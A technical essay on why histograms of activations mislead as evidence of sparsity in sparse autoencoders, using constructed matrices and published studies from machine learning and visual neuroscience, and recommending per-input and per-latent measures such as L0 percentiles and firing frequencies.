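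*A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (2018) makes a similar inference. It defines a sparse representation as one in which most values for a given sample are zero or close to zero. Activations should therefore be low on average, which it takes to mean that units usually do not fire. The tutorial then treats each unit as a variable that either fires or doesn't, and under that assumption a low average does mean rare firing. But ReLU latents have no fixed "on" value. A latent that fires at 5 on 1% of inputs has the same average activation, 0.05, as one that fires at 0.05 on every input.

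### A share is not a count

In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, if 97% of the values in the histogram are zero, about 983 latents are still active on the average input. An L0 of 50 would require 99.85% zeros. The bars at zero would be almost the same height in both histograms, although one code uses about twenty times as many latents as the other.

*The Deepfake Detective* (2025), which applies sparse autoencoders to a network that detects faked images, gives the example of a layer with an average sparsity of 95%. It takes this to mean that 5% of the latents are active at a time, and treats it as a sign of "highly disentangled or focused features". But 5% is about 51 latents in a dictionary of 1,024 and about 52,429 in one of 1,048,576. Because the figure is an average, a particular input can also activate more or less than 5% of the latents.

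The share of zeros can mislead when an autoencoder's design fixes the mean L0 during training, because the share then follows from the settings. This applies to the autoencoders in three papers. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) trains one on a network that designs molecules. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) uses one to study a model that writes chest X-ray reports. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses one on a speech model.

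| Autoencoder | Width | Mean L0 | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 1,024 | 64 | 93.8% |
| X-ray reports | 16,384 | 256 | 98.4% |
| Speech | 4,096 | 32 | 99.2% |

The X-ray autoencoder would have a taller peak at zero than the molecule autoencoder, yet it uses four times as many latents per input.

Even an untrained encoder can produce a peak at zero. Suppose a ReLU encoder with no bias receives noise that is symmetric about zero, so that x and −x are equally likely. Each latent's score on −x is the negative of its score on x, so the ReLU sets one of the two to zero. Half of all activation values are therefore exactly zero, whatever the weights are. With 16,384 latents, an average of 8,192 are still active on each input.

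The plot would still look sparse, even though the encoder has learned nothing. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the bins are 0.1 wide, the first bar contains 54% of the values and the next one 3.9%. Subtracting 2 from every score would raise the share of zeros to 97.7%, but about 373 latents would still be active.

In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) analyze how the bias affects sparsity in older types of autoencoder. If the data have an average of zero and the encoder has no bias, each unit's average score stays at zero throughout training. The unit can then be inactive on most inputs only if the remaining few give it much higher scores, and limits on the size of the weights restrict how high those scores can be. They conclude that units need a bias to become sparse. In their experiments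 on handwritten digits and small image patches, a training penalty affected sparsity mainly by lowering the biases, and much less by changing the direction of the weights, which determines what a unit responds to. In those autoencoders, a higher peak at zero was therefore mostly evidence of lower biases.

### Near zero is not zero

The sigmoid and softplus functions, unlike ReLU, approach zero without reaching it, so counting every value above zero as active would make every unit active on every input. For these two functions, Arpit and colleagues count a unit as active only above 0.1, while for ReLU they use a threshold of zero. *SynthSAEBench* also counts any value above zero as firing. With tanh, the inactive value is −1, as the 2018 tutorial points out, so a peak at zero would consist of units halfway between their two extremes.

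A histogram blurs these differences because the bar at zero covers a range of values. Suppose 1,000 latents are all active on each of 1,000 inputs, and their million activations follow an exponential distribution (many small values and progressively fewer large ones) with an average of 0.1 and a maximum of about 1.4. If the histogram divides this range into 100 equal bins, the first bin contains about 13% of the values. If a single activation is then changed to 50, the bins become 0.5 wide and the first one contains 99.3% of the values. The outlier created this peak without changing L0, which is 1,000 on every input in both cases.

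The scale of the activations has a similar effect when the bins are fixed. Multiplying every activation by ten while keeping the bins 0.5 wide lowers the first bar from 99.3% to about 39%. As with L1, this makes two histograms hard to compare unless the decoder directions have unit length and the inputs have the same scale.

Narrower bins help distinguish exact zeros from small nonzero values. A peak of exact zeros stays the same height however narrow the bins are, but in the exponential example, reducing the bin width from 0.5 to 0.01 lowers the first bar from 99.3% to 9.5%. Counting the exact zeros and printing the number next to the plot is simpler still.

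A linear count axis can also hide large differences in sparsity. Suppose 99% of the values are zero and the other 1% are spread evenly over 50 bins. If the bar at zero is 10 centimeters tall, each of the others is 0.02 millimeters tall. With 97% zeros, they would be 0.06 millimeters tall, which is also too short to see. But in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, 99% zeros means 328 active latents, while 97% means 983.

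A logarithmic count axis makes the tail visible, and a tail three times as large is clearly higher on the plot. But it also makes the tail look much larger relative to the peak than it is, and readers have to add up the bars to find the tail's share. If the activation values are on a logarithmic axis instead, exact zeros can't be plotted, so any peak at the left-hand end consists of small but non-zero activations.

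### Three matrices with the same histogram

Even a perfect count of exact zeros doesn't show where they are in the activation matrix. For example, three matrices could each have 1,000 inputs and 1,000 latents, with 10,000 entries equal to 1 and the other 990,000 equal to zero.

- In matrix A, each input activates 10 latents and each latent fires on 10 inputs.
- In matrix B, the same 10 latents fire on every input and the other 990 are dead.
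- In matrix C, 10 inputs activate all 1,000 latents and the other 990 inputs activate none.

All three have the same pooled histogram, with 99% of the values at zero and 1% at one. Mean L0 is 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 in each case. Every active latent has an activation of 1, so mean L1 is 10 as well. Counting along the rows and down the columns separates them:

| Matrix | L0 of each input | Firing frequency of each latent |
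|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for all inputs | 1% for all latents |
| B | 10 for all inputs | 100% for 10 latents, 0 for 990 |
| C | 1,000 for 10 inputs, 0 for 990 | 1% for all latents |

The row counts expose C, and the column counts expose B.

This also holds when the entries are unequal, because shuffling the entries of any activation matrix leaves the pooled histogram, mean L0 and mean L1 unchanged. Even an exact share of zeros therefore provides no more information than mean L0.

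Reconstruction error rules out only some of these arrangements. With equal entries, B gives the same reconstruction for every input, so it explains none of the variance. But if its ten live latents vary in strength, B compresses each input into ten numbers and leaves the other 990 latents unused. It could then reconstruct quite well on data that vary mainly in a few directions.

Arpit and colleagues guarded against this problem by tracking dead units separately. Their main measure, the average activation fraction, is the share of entries in the whole activation matrix that are non-zero (or above 0.1 for sigmoid and softplus), and a code can also reach a low fraction by leaving most of its units dead. In one set of experiments with 1,000 ReLU units and fixed-length weights, the number of dead units began to rise only once the fraction had fallen to about 0.05.

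Trained autoencoders can partly resemble B, because a few of their latents fire on nearly every input. Bouzid and colleagues measured firing frequencies on 500,000 inputs and found that one latent fired on 99.3% of them and another on 86.8%. In a pooled histogram of the same data, each of these latents would contribute one in every 16,384 entries, or about 0.006%, so the plot would look the same without them.

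### Latents that fire in groups

Even combined, row and column counts don't show which latents fire together. In matrix D, the latents form 100 groups of ten, and so do the inputs. Each group of inputs activates a different group of latents and no others. Every input has an L0 of 10 and every latent fires on 10 inputs, just as in A.

A and D differ in which latents fire together. We can arrange A so that no two latents share more than one input. (For example, input i can activate latents i, i+1, i+6, i+10, i+23, i+26, i+34, i+41, i+53 and i+55, wrapping around to 1 after 1,000.) Each latent then fires once with each of 90 others. In D, each latent always fires with the same nine others.

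This affects how to interpret an L0 of 10. The ten latents of a group in D always have the same activations, so a single latent could replace them, with a decoder direction equal to the sum of their ten directions. The reconstruction would stay the same and mean L0 would fall from 10 to 1. The latents in A can't be merged this way because any two usually fire on different inputs. A person interpreting D one latent at a time would study ten latents that respond to the same inputs, and couldn't detect this duplication from the row or column counts.

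To detect such groups, a researcher has to count how often pairs of latents fire together. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, which is a lot to plot, but the researcher can still list the latents that most often fire with each one.

### A published example from yeast genetics

In *Learning a hierarchical representation of the yeast transcriptomic machinery using an autoencoder*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2016) offer a histogram of this kind as evidence of sparsity. They trained autoencoders on 1,909 yeast microarrays, which record how genes respond to a change in the cell, and wanted about 10% of the units in the first hidden layer to encode each microarray. To show the effect of the sparsity penalty, they present a histogram of unit states over all the microarrays.

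Their autoencoder is an older type in which each unit is either on or off, and the network computes the probability that it is on. Values near zero are less of a problem here, because the probabilities for one microarray add up to the expected number of active units. Pooling is still a problem, because the penalty pushes each unit's average over all microarrays (a column) towards a target, whereas the aim is for each microarray (a row) to use 10% of the units. Suppose every unit were on for the same 10% of microarrays and off for the rest. Each unit's average would meet the target exactly and 90% of the histogram would be at zero, but the matrix would resemble C.

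Training is unlikely to produce such a network because it would reconstruct the microarrays very badly, but the histogram adds nothing to that argument. The histogram is better evidence on the narrower question of whether the penalty turned units off, because Chen and colleagues also trained an autoencoder without the penalty, and the two can be compared. They also matched hidden units to known transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, so they didn't rely on sparsity alone.

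One example from 2016 doesn't show that the practice is common, least of all among researchers who study language models. The X-ray and speech studies plot firing frequencies instead.

### What a histogram of activations can show

A pooled histogram is better at refuting sparsity than at establishing it. Every exact zero falls in the bin that contains zero, so the share of values outside that bin sets a lower limit on mean L0:

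$$\text{mean } L0 \;\geq\; F \times (1 - \text{share in the bin containing zero})$$

In the noise example, the first bin contained 54% of the values, so at least 7,500 of the 16,384 latents must be active on average (the true figure is 8,192). If a histogram has no mass at zero, almost every latent is active on almost every input, and the code isn't sparse by L0. A tall bar at zero doesn't set an upper limit on the number of active latents, because all the values in it could be slightly above zero.

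A histogram of a single latent's nonzero activations can also be useful. If a latent fires on 1% of 100,000 inputs, removing the 99,000 zeros leaves 1,000 activations, and the plot shows how strong they are. They may cluster around one value, or most may be barely above zero. In the second case, a count of active latents will depend heavily on the threshold for counting a latent as active. The plot needs the firing frequency next to it, because without the zeros it doesn't show how rarely the latent fires.

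Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, plot a single latent that has no exact zeros to remove. In a bilinear autoencoder, the encoder projects the input onto two directions and multiplies the results:

$$f_j(x) = (l_j \cdot x)\,(r_j \cdot x)$$

No activation function follows the product, so it is zero only if the input is exactly at right angles to one of the directions, which almost never happens. The paper's standard dictionary has 16,384 latents, so by a strict count, L0 is about 16,384 on every input.

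To check whether such a latent could still be selective, Dooms and Gauderis chose one that responds to possessive pronouns such as "their" and "her" and sampled 128,000 of its activations. Of these, 99% had magnitudes below 0.00002, which leaves about 1,280 larger ones. They report that other latents have distributions of roughly the same shape, sometimes with a longer or denser tail.

This is better evidence than a pooled histogram because it describes a single latent, which is one column of the activation matrix. It supports the claim that this latent responds strongly to few inputs, provided that 0.00002 is small compared with the latent's strong activations. We can't tell this from the number alone, because the scale of the activations is arbitrary. The plot's logarithmic count axis makes the tail visible but also makes the peak look much broader than it is.

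The plot doesn't show how many latents respond strongly to the same input. If every latent exceeded the same cut-off on 1% of inputs, an average of about 164 latents would exceed it on each input. These strong responses could be spread evenly over the inputs, as in A, or concentrated on a few, as in C.

It is also unclear what made the latent selective. According to the text, the autoencoder had no sparsity penalty, but the caption gives a penalty coefficient of 1, the highest value tried. If the text is right, the latent became selective without a sparsity penalty, which would be a more interesting result.

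Another plot in the same study shows a version of the Hoyer measure for each latent. About 2% of the latents remained dense at the highest penalty, which is about 330 latents if the dictionary had the standard width. A pooled histogram would have merged their activations into the tail.

### Three plots that look similar

Three other histograms can look much like a pooled histogram, but a peak near zero means something different in each. N is again the number of inputs, and F is the number of latents.

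| Histogram of | Number of values | Meaning of a peak near zero |
|---|---|---|
| All activations (pooled) | N × F | many entries are inactive or weak |
| Firing frequencies | F | many latents are dead or rarely fire |
| Active latents per input | N | many inputs activate few latents or none |
| Decoder projections, for one latent | N | many inputs are nearly at right angles to its decoder direction |

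Histograms of firing frequencies are the easiest to confuse with pooled ones, but a peak near zero in a firing-frequency histogram can be a bad sign. The speech study reports as a good sign that its histogram has no large mass near zero, since such a mass would mean many latents were inactive. It also found no dead latents by its criterion of a million tokens.

Like many such plots, the one in the speech study has a logarithmic axis. That axis can't show a frequency of zero, so readers also need the number of dead latents, the ones that never fire.

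The molecule study also plots firing frequencies and average activations for a smaller autoencoder with 128 latents. At a threshold of 0.1, the average firing frequency was 0.105, or about 13 latents per molecule. More than half of the latents fired on fewer than 10% of molecules, but the most active fired on 66.6%. The average activations are weaker evidence of sparsity than these frequencies. Most were near zero and a few were high, which A S and colleagues describe as a sparse, selective pattern. But a latent that is weakly active on every molecule can also have an average near zero, and a few high averages would be just as consistent with matrix B.

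A histogram of the number of active latents per input shows how L0 varies. For A, B and D it would have a single bar at 10, and for C it would have a tall bar at 0 and a tiny one at 1,000. The histogram adds little for a TopK autoencoder. It would be useful for the larger autoencoder in the molecule study, which uses BatchTopK and so fixes only the average L0, at 64.

A decoder projection is the dot product of an input with a latent's decoder direction. Researchers use these projections to diagnose the dictionary, but they are not activations. No activation function has set any of them to zero, so a peak at zero doesn't show how many latents are inactive. Even projections onto a random direction can peak at zero. If the inputs are unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions with no preferred direction, their projections onto any fixed unit vector average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about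 0.016. Real activation vectors have preferred directions, so their projections may spread more widely or center on another value.

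## Peaked responses and few active neurons in studies of the brain

In the 1990s, vision researchers took a response histogram with a sharp peak at zero and long tails as a sign of a sparse code, in which each image activates few neurons. Later studies of model codes and animal recordings found that a peaked histogram for each neuron does not reliably indicate how many neurons respond to an image. In the matrices below, each row is an image or a moment of a film, and each column is a neuron or a model unit.

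### How kurtosis became the mark of a sparse code

Simple cells are neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) that respond to local patterns of a certain orientation and scale. Natural images are redundant, because neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Field (1987) suggested that simple cells suit a code that moves this redundancy into the response distributions of single units. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, called the goal a "sparse distributed" code, in which all cells are equally likely to respond across the whole set of images, but each is unlikely to respond to any one image.

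Field proposed kurtosis as the signature of this code. Kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are very large. In tests on 55 natural scenes, kurtosis peaked when the bandwidths of the model's filters matched those of cells in the visual cortex. The definition of the code covers both rows and columns, but the kurtosis of a unit's responses describes only one column.

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field conjectured that a small number of descriptors from a large set can represent any given image. They therefore looked for a code in which each coefficient's distribution has a single peak around zero. This is the same step from rows (all coefficients for one image) to columns (one coefficient across images). In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996), they add that the distribution should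 have heavy tails. Such a distribution has low entropy, which they expected to reduce the dependence between units.

Olshausen and Field's model resembles a sparse autoencoder. It rebuilds a small patch of an image as a sum of learned patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient, with a penalty on the coefficients. After training on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, most of its 192 patterns looked like the edges and bars that simple cells respond to. As evidence of sparseness, they show a histogram averaged over all coefficients. Its kurtosis was 20, compared with 7.0 for random patterns under the same penalty.

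The inference from columns to rows is sound if the units are independent and have the same response distribution. If each unit is rarely active and the units don't tend to fire together, few will be active at once. Olshausen and Field kept the variance of all coefficients equal, but they aimed for independence without guaranteeing it. But their penalty acted on each image separately, so their case for few active units didn't depend on the histogram alone.

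### Lifetime kurtosis and population sparseness

Many later studies treated the two kinds of sparseness as interchangeable. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, credit Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) with pointing out that the two need to be distinguished. Willmore and Tolhurst compared several biologically inspired codes for images, including Gabor-like codes, whose units respond to local edges much as simple cells do, and principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variation between images each captures.

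Kurtosis along the rows, the Treves-Rolls index, and activity sparseness (the share of units below a threshold) all measure population sparseness, and they agreed closely. Lifetime kurtosis, computed down the columns, was uncorrelated with population sparseness. The Gabor-like codes had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness, although researchers had often assumed that both were high. Principal components, the standard example of a code that is *not* sparse, had the highest population sparseness.

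A constructed example shows how this can happen. Take two matrices with 100 units each. In both, 99% of the activations come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% from one with a standard deviation of 10. In the "loud unit" matrix, the large activations all belong to one unit, on every input. In the "loud input" matrix, they belong to one input in every hundred, across all units. With kurtosis taken around zero, so that a normal distribution scores 3, the results are:

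| | Down a typical column | Along a typical row | All entries pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud unit | 3 | about 26 | 76.5 |
| Loud input | 76.5 | about 3 | 76.5 |

(The 26 is for an input on which the loud unit's activation is 10.) The pooled histograms are identical, but the row and column scores are nearly reversed.

Principal components resemble the loud unit. The coarsest patterns account for most of the variation in natural images, so the first few components are large on almost every image and dominate its row. Gabor-like units are closer to the loud input, because nearly all of them respond weakly to a patch of sky, while many respond strongly to a patch of foliage. This difference probably explains the surprising ranking. Principal components score high because the same few units dominate each time, as in matrix B of the previous section.

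The ranking isn't robust. In *A comparison of natural-image-based models of simple-cell coding*, Willmore, Watters and Tolhurst found that sparseness scores depend strongly on how researchers preprocess the images, and also on the size of the filters. When they controlled for these factors, the Olshausen-Field code was somewhat sparser than principal components, but by less than one might have expected. They needed a separate measure to distinguish the two codes clearly. This was dispersal, which is roughly how evenly a code spreads its activity over the units.

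### Peaks that come from the images

The loud input matrix also illustrates an older objection to kurtosis. Its columns are peaked only because some inputs are stronger than others. Natural images vary in the same way, with flat regions next to busy ones. If a filter ignores overall brightness, this variation in local contrast is enough to predict the distribution of its outputs well, including the kurtosis. High kurtosis is therefore weak evidence that the filter has found interesting structure in the images.

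Searching for the filter with the highest kurtosis can even select a bad one. In one set of tests, the filter with the highest kurtosis subtracted one pixel from its neighbor, and it had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio of all the filters tried. These results don't rule out a sparse code in the brain, but they show that a peaked output should be compared with a baseline. In Olshausen and Field's experiment, random patterns already gave a kurtosis of 7.0, so the informative result is the rise from that value to 20. They attribute the starting value to the sparsity penalty, though variation in contrast may have contributed.

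### Recordings from monkeys

Lehky and colleagues had enough data to compute both kinds of sparseness on the same matrix. In two macaques, they recorded how 674 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, responded to 806 photographs. Each photograph appeared for about a tenth of a second, typically ten times, and the matrix contains each neuron's average firing rate for each photograph. They computed the kurtosis of each neuron's column to measure its selectivity, and of each photograph's row to measure population sparseness, subtracting 3 so that a normal distribution scores 0.

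The median kurtosis was 1.88 for single neurons and 9.61 for the population. An earlier study had found no difference between the two in the same region, but it had much less data, and small samples tend to miss the rare large responses that raise kurtosis. Both scores rose as Lehky and colleagues included more images or neurons, and the population score rose faster.

They then looked for the source of the high population score. They point out that if 99 neurons fired at 10 spikes per second to every image and one fired at 100, the population would look very sparse even though no neuron distinguished between images. (The kurtosis would be about 95.) To guard against this, they divided each neuron's responses by its mean, which lowered the median only to 7.98. Dividing by the standard deviation instead lowered population sparseness below the single-neuron level.

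Removing neurons gave a similar result. Population sparseness hardly changed without the 10% most selective neurons, but it fell sharply without the 10% with the widest response ranges. Most of the apparent population sparseness therefore came from differences in scale between neurons, and little of it came from different selective neurons responding to different stimuli.

Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) describe a related problem, which they call pseudosparse coding, in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*. Treating sparseness as a sign of efficient coding assumes that each image activates a different random set of neurons, but the statistics can also look sparse when the same neurons respond strongly to most images. Their "pseudosparseness index" is the average correlation between the population's responses to different images. It was high in every data set they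 examined, covering seven areas of macaque cortex.

*Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex* (Willmore, Mazer and Gallant, 2011) tested whether the brain maximizes lifetime sparseness, using recordings from macaques viewing natural images. Lifetime sparseness did not increase from V1 to V2 or from V2 to V4, which are later visual areas. The paper also shows that a code can have high lifetime sparseness however many spikes it uses, because the measure is scale-free.

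Responses in all three areas were close to an exponential distribution, which has its peak at zero and a long tail. Sparse coding could explain that shape, but so could neurons transmitting as much information as possible on a limited energy budget, because the exponential has the highest entropy of any distribution of non-negative firing rates with a given mean. Willmore and colleagues consider their results consistent with this alternative. Olshausen and Field, by contrast, had sought a peaked distribution because it has low entropy for its variance.

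Researchers still disagree about how sparse V1 is. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes visual neurons as distributed rather than strongly sparse. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that only about 0.5% of neurons responded to a natural image at half their maximum or more, though this figure depends on the half-maximum threshold. That experiment imaged a large population simultaneously in awake macaques, so it did not have to combine separate recordings. Its population and lifetime figures were comparable, which shows that the two measures can agree.

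### The need for a reference value

A high score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009), Berkes, White and Fiser blame the lack of reference values for the inconclusive debate over whether V1 is optimized for sparseness. They therefore asked whether sparseness changes in the direction the theory predicts.

They first predicted that sparseness should rise as a young animal's visual system adapts to its surroundings, as it did in a sparse coding model they trained on natural images. They recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets, from when the eyes open at about 30 days to adulthood, while the animals watched scenes from a film. They computed the Treves-Rolls index down columns and along rows, reversed so that higher means sparser, and also measured activity sparseness. All three measures fell with age, with rank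 correlations of −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79. Over the same period the neurons became more dependent on one another.

The second prediction was that light anesthesia with isoflurane would lower sparseness. In a sparse coding model, units compete to explain an image, and weakening the connections between them makes the code less sparse. Isoflurane at light doses disrupts such connections in the cortex but leaves most of the visual input intact. In three rats watching a film, however, all three measures of sparseness rose with the dose. This suggests that a high score is not enough to show that a code is well optimized.

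Berkes and colleagues often recorded several neurons on one electrode and added their spikes together. This lowers the sparseness scores, but they argue it doesn't affect comparisons between conditions. Anesthesia reduced firing overall. The reversed Treves-Rolls index rises if all firing rates fall by the same amount, so part of its increase under anesthesia may reflect lower firing rates.

The ferret result is less damaging to the theory than it first appears, because a sparse coding model can also become less sparse as it learns. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) trained a model whose neurons adjust their firing thresholds to keep a target firing rate. Sparseness fell during learning when the initial thresholds were high and inhibition between neurons was strong, but rose when both were lower, and the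 two versions ended at nearly the same level. Zylberberg and DeWeese also made sparseness fall in Olshausen and Field's model by starting it with small random patterns.

A network that starts out very sparse can therefore become less sparse and still be sparse. Zylberberg and DeWeese distinguish whether one network is sparser than another from whether a network is sparse at all. They simulated learning, so their results don't explain the effect of anesthesia.

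### What carries over to autoencoders

Several problems with measuring sparseness in neural recordings don't arise with autoencoders. Lehky and colleagues sampled 674 neurons from a much larger population, and they would have missed any cell that was silent while the electrode advanced. They also couldn't be sure that a response recorded as zero was truly zero. One spike in ten presentations of 140 milliseconds corresponds to about 0.7 spikes per second, so a neuron with a lower rate could easily register as zero. An autoencoder's activations have no such noise, and the common designs produce exact zeros. Researchers can also count every latent, including the dead ones, though they still test only a sample of inputs.

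Counting active latents also removes part of the conflict between rows and columns, because mean L0 and average firing frequency always rise and fall together in dictionaries of the same width. Lifetime and population kurtosis don't always move together. The conflict can return when researchers score an autoencoder's rows and columns with kurtosis, the Hoyer measure or the Treves-Rolls index.

Differences in scale between units also affect those measures. A few latents with large activations can make every row look sparse, even if the decoder directions all have unit length. Recomputing the score after dividing each live latent's activations by their standard deviation over inputs, as Lehky and colleagues did with neurons, would show how much of it comes from such latents.

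The problem of strong and weak inputs also applies to sparse autoencoders. Activation vectors differ in length, and a latent's histogram can have a heavy tail because some vectors are long, much as high-contrast patches produce heavy tails in the outputs of image filters. With a ReLU encoder whose biases are negative, a longer vector in the same direction can also push more scores above zero, so L0 may vary with length. Plotting L0 against input length would show whether it does.

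## How many latents fire on each input in trained autoencoders

An autoencoder's active latents are easy to count, but the count is harder to interpret. Papers usually report only the average count, which can hide large differences between inputs.

### When L0 is a setting

A TopK autoencoder with k = 32 has an L0 of 32 by design, so measuring L0 only confirms that the code works as intended. L0 would also be 32 if the same 32 latents fired on every input.

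*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* reports that the average share of active latents matches 32/4,096, or 0.78%, and presents this as confirmation that the sparsity rule works. The claim is fair because the encoder applies a ReLU before selecting the top 32, so tokens with fewer than 32 positive scores would have lowered the average. But an untrained encoder would normally pass the same test, because about half of its 4,096 scores would be positive.

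The speech study also reports a normalized reconstruction error of 0.129, and the researchers acknowledge that sparsity per token is guaranteed by construction. They base their claim about emotion instead on a comparison that could have shown no difference. They generated the same sentences in the same voice with neutral and emotional delivery, and measured how much more often each latent fired in the emotional versions. Most latents showed little difference, but the six they selected for anger fired in every angry version and in none of the matching neutral ones.

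*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) states that L0 is fixed at k and instead records L1, which can still vary between inputs.

You also can't tell from a fixed L0 whether a dictionary fits some text poorly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million latents and k = 64 on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers trained it on the base model's activations on pretraining documents, then applied it to later versions' activations on chat conversations. If the dictionary fitted the chats poorly, L0 would still be 64 in both settings, but the reconstruction error would be higher on the chats.

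When an autoencoder uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty, L0 isn't set in advance and has to be measured. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning in language models, reports mean L0 values from 219 for one task in Arabic to 301 for another in English. This difference may come from the autoencoders rather than from the English task needing more concepts, because the study seems to have trained a separate autoencoder for each task and language, and the layer also depended on the task. Each autoencoder was trained on at most about 420,000 tokens, or fewer than four for each of its 114,688 latents. To compare two kinds of text by L0, researchers should run both through the same autoencoder.

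JumpReLU autoencoders used to belong with the ReLU ones here, but newer training methods aim at a chosen L0. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe Google's open collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models. They choose a target L0* and add this penalty for each input:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L0^*}\,\big(L0(x) - L0^*\big)^2$$

The squared difference, averaged over inputs, equals the squared gap between mean L0 and the target plus the variance of L0. As written, the penalty therefore pulls the mean towards the target and discourages large differences in how many latents fire on each input. Even the spread of L0 in these autoencoders would then partly result from the training method. The mean may not match the target exactly. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the public descriptions of these models give ranges of roughly 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150.

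### The distribution behind the mean

BatchTopK fixes the average and lets individual inputs differ. The plot in which Bussmann and colleagues found counts from one latent to more than 80 has a separate peak at its left-hand end, which comes from the start-of-text token. This is a marker placed before the text, so the language model has nothing to process yet. (They don't state k for the plotted autoencoder, but their main comparisons use 32.)

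Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2. Mutual Choice selects the largest scores in the whole batch, much as BatchTopK does. Its distribution of active latents per token has two peaks, and the lower one, at about 10 latents, comes from the start-of-text token. That token always produces the same activation vector, so Ayonrinde argues that a better autoencoder could reconstruct it with a single latent.

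Both papers interpret the variation as a sign that the autoencoder uses more latents on inputs that are harder to reconstruct. A more mundane explanation is that longer activation vectors produce higher scores, so more of their latents are selected from the batch. Length can't explain Ayonrinde's two peaks, because the training setup rescales every input to the same length. But the start-of-text token is an extreme case, and its low count doesn't show that the differences among ordinary tokens also reflect reconstruction difficulty.

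BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK at the same average L0, which is better evidence for ordinary tokens. The start-of-text token is unlikely to account for much of the improvement. If each 128-token sequence begins with this token, and it uses one latent instead of 32, that frees only about 0.24 extra latents for each of the other 127 tokens.

For the same reason, the second peak barely changes the mean. If an average of 32 latents fire per token across all 128 tokens, and only one fires on the first token, the other 127 tokens average 32.2.

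### Which summary answers which question

Suppose that of 1,000 inputs, 900 activate 20 latents each, 90 activate 60, and 10 activate 860. The mean is 32 latents per input, although no input activates 32. The 10 inputs with 860 active latents account for 27% of all activations.

| Summary of L0 | Value here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32 | How much activity is there in total? |
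| Median | 20 | How many latents does a typical input use? |
| 95th percentile | 60 | How many latents would a person have to read on a demanding input? |
| Maximum | 860 | Did any input in the sample use a large part of the dictionary? |

For a TopK autoencoder with k = 32, all four values would normally be 32.

The mean is the figure to use when comparing autoencoders of the same width at the same reconstruction error, and it is the only one of the four that determines the average firing frequency. It limits the rest of the distribution only weakly. Because counts can't be negative, at most one input in ten can have an L0 of ten times the mean or more, so a mean of 32 still allows up to 10% of inputs to activate 320 latents or more.

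To support the claim that few latents fire on *any* input, a study should report a high percentile of L0 and the maximum. It should also report the number of inputs, because the maximum can rise but never fall as the sample grows. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports an "empty-code rate", the share of inputs that activate no latents. On these inputs, the autoencoder returns only its decoder bias. The rate was zero in the autoencoders the study selected, which a mean L0 could not have shown.

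### Choices that change the count

*Special tokens.* *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, leaves out start-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens because some autoencoders never trained on them. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) and McDougall and colleagues also exclude these tokens. Including the start-of-text token usually changes mean L0 very little, but including padding, which fills short texts to a fixed length, can change it a lot. If a 32-token text sits in a 128-token window, three quarters of the positions are padding. With a mean L0 of 40 on the text and 4 on the padding, the mean over all positions would be 13.

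Unusual tokens can distort the reconstruction figure much more than they distort L0. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that a few tokens, including the first in every sample, have activation vectors 10 to 100 times longer than any other token's. In several layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. Masking special tokens wouldn't remove all of these, since some were digits or ordinary words near the start of a text. The study therefore excludes tokens whose activation vectors have a squared length more than 20 times the median. Researchers who do this should also compute L0 on only the remaining tokens, so that both figures describe the same data.

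McDougall and colleagues measure L0 on text from the same distribution as the training data. If an autoencoder uses a ReLU or a fixed threshold, its L0 may be different on chats, code or another language, so a published value may not apply to a new use.

Under BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. In the first section's example, with k = 2, input A had scores of 2.1, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.9, and input B had scores of 0.2, −1.0, 0.1 and 0.4. When both inputs are in the same batch, A activates three latents and B activates one, but each activates two when processed alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives this dependence as the reason for switching to a global threshold after training.

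The smallest score kept in that batch was 0.3. If 0.3 becomes the threshold, A activates three latents and B activates one, whatever other inputs are in the batch. But on new text made up entirely of inputs like A, mean L0 would be 3, while the batch rule would keep it at 2. The k of a BatchTopK autoencoder therefore gives its mean L0 during training, and researchers have to measure L0 again when they use the threshold.

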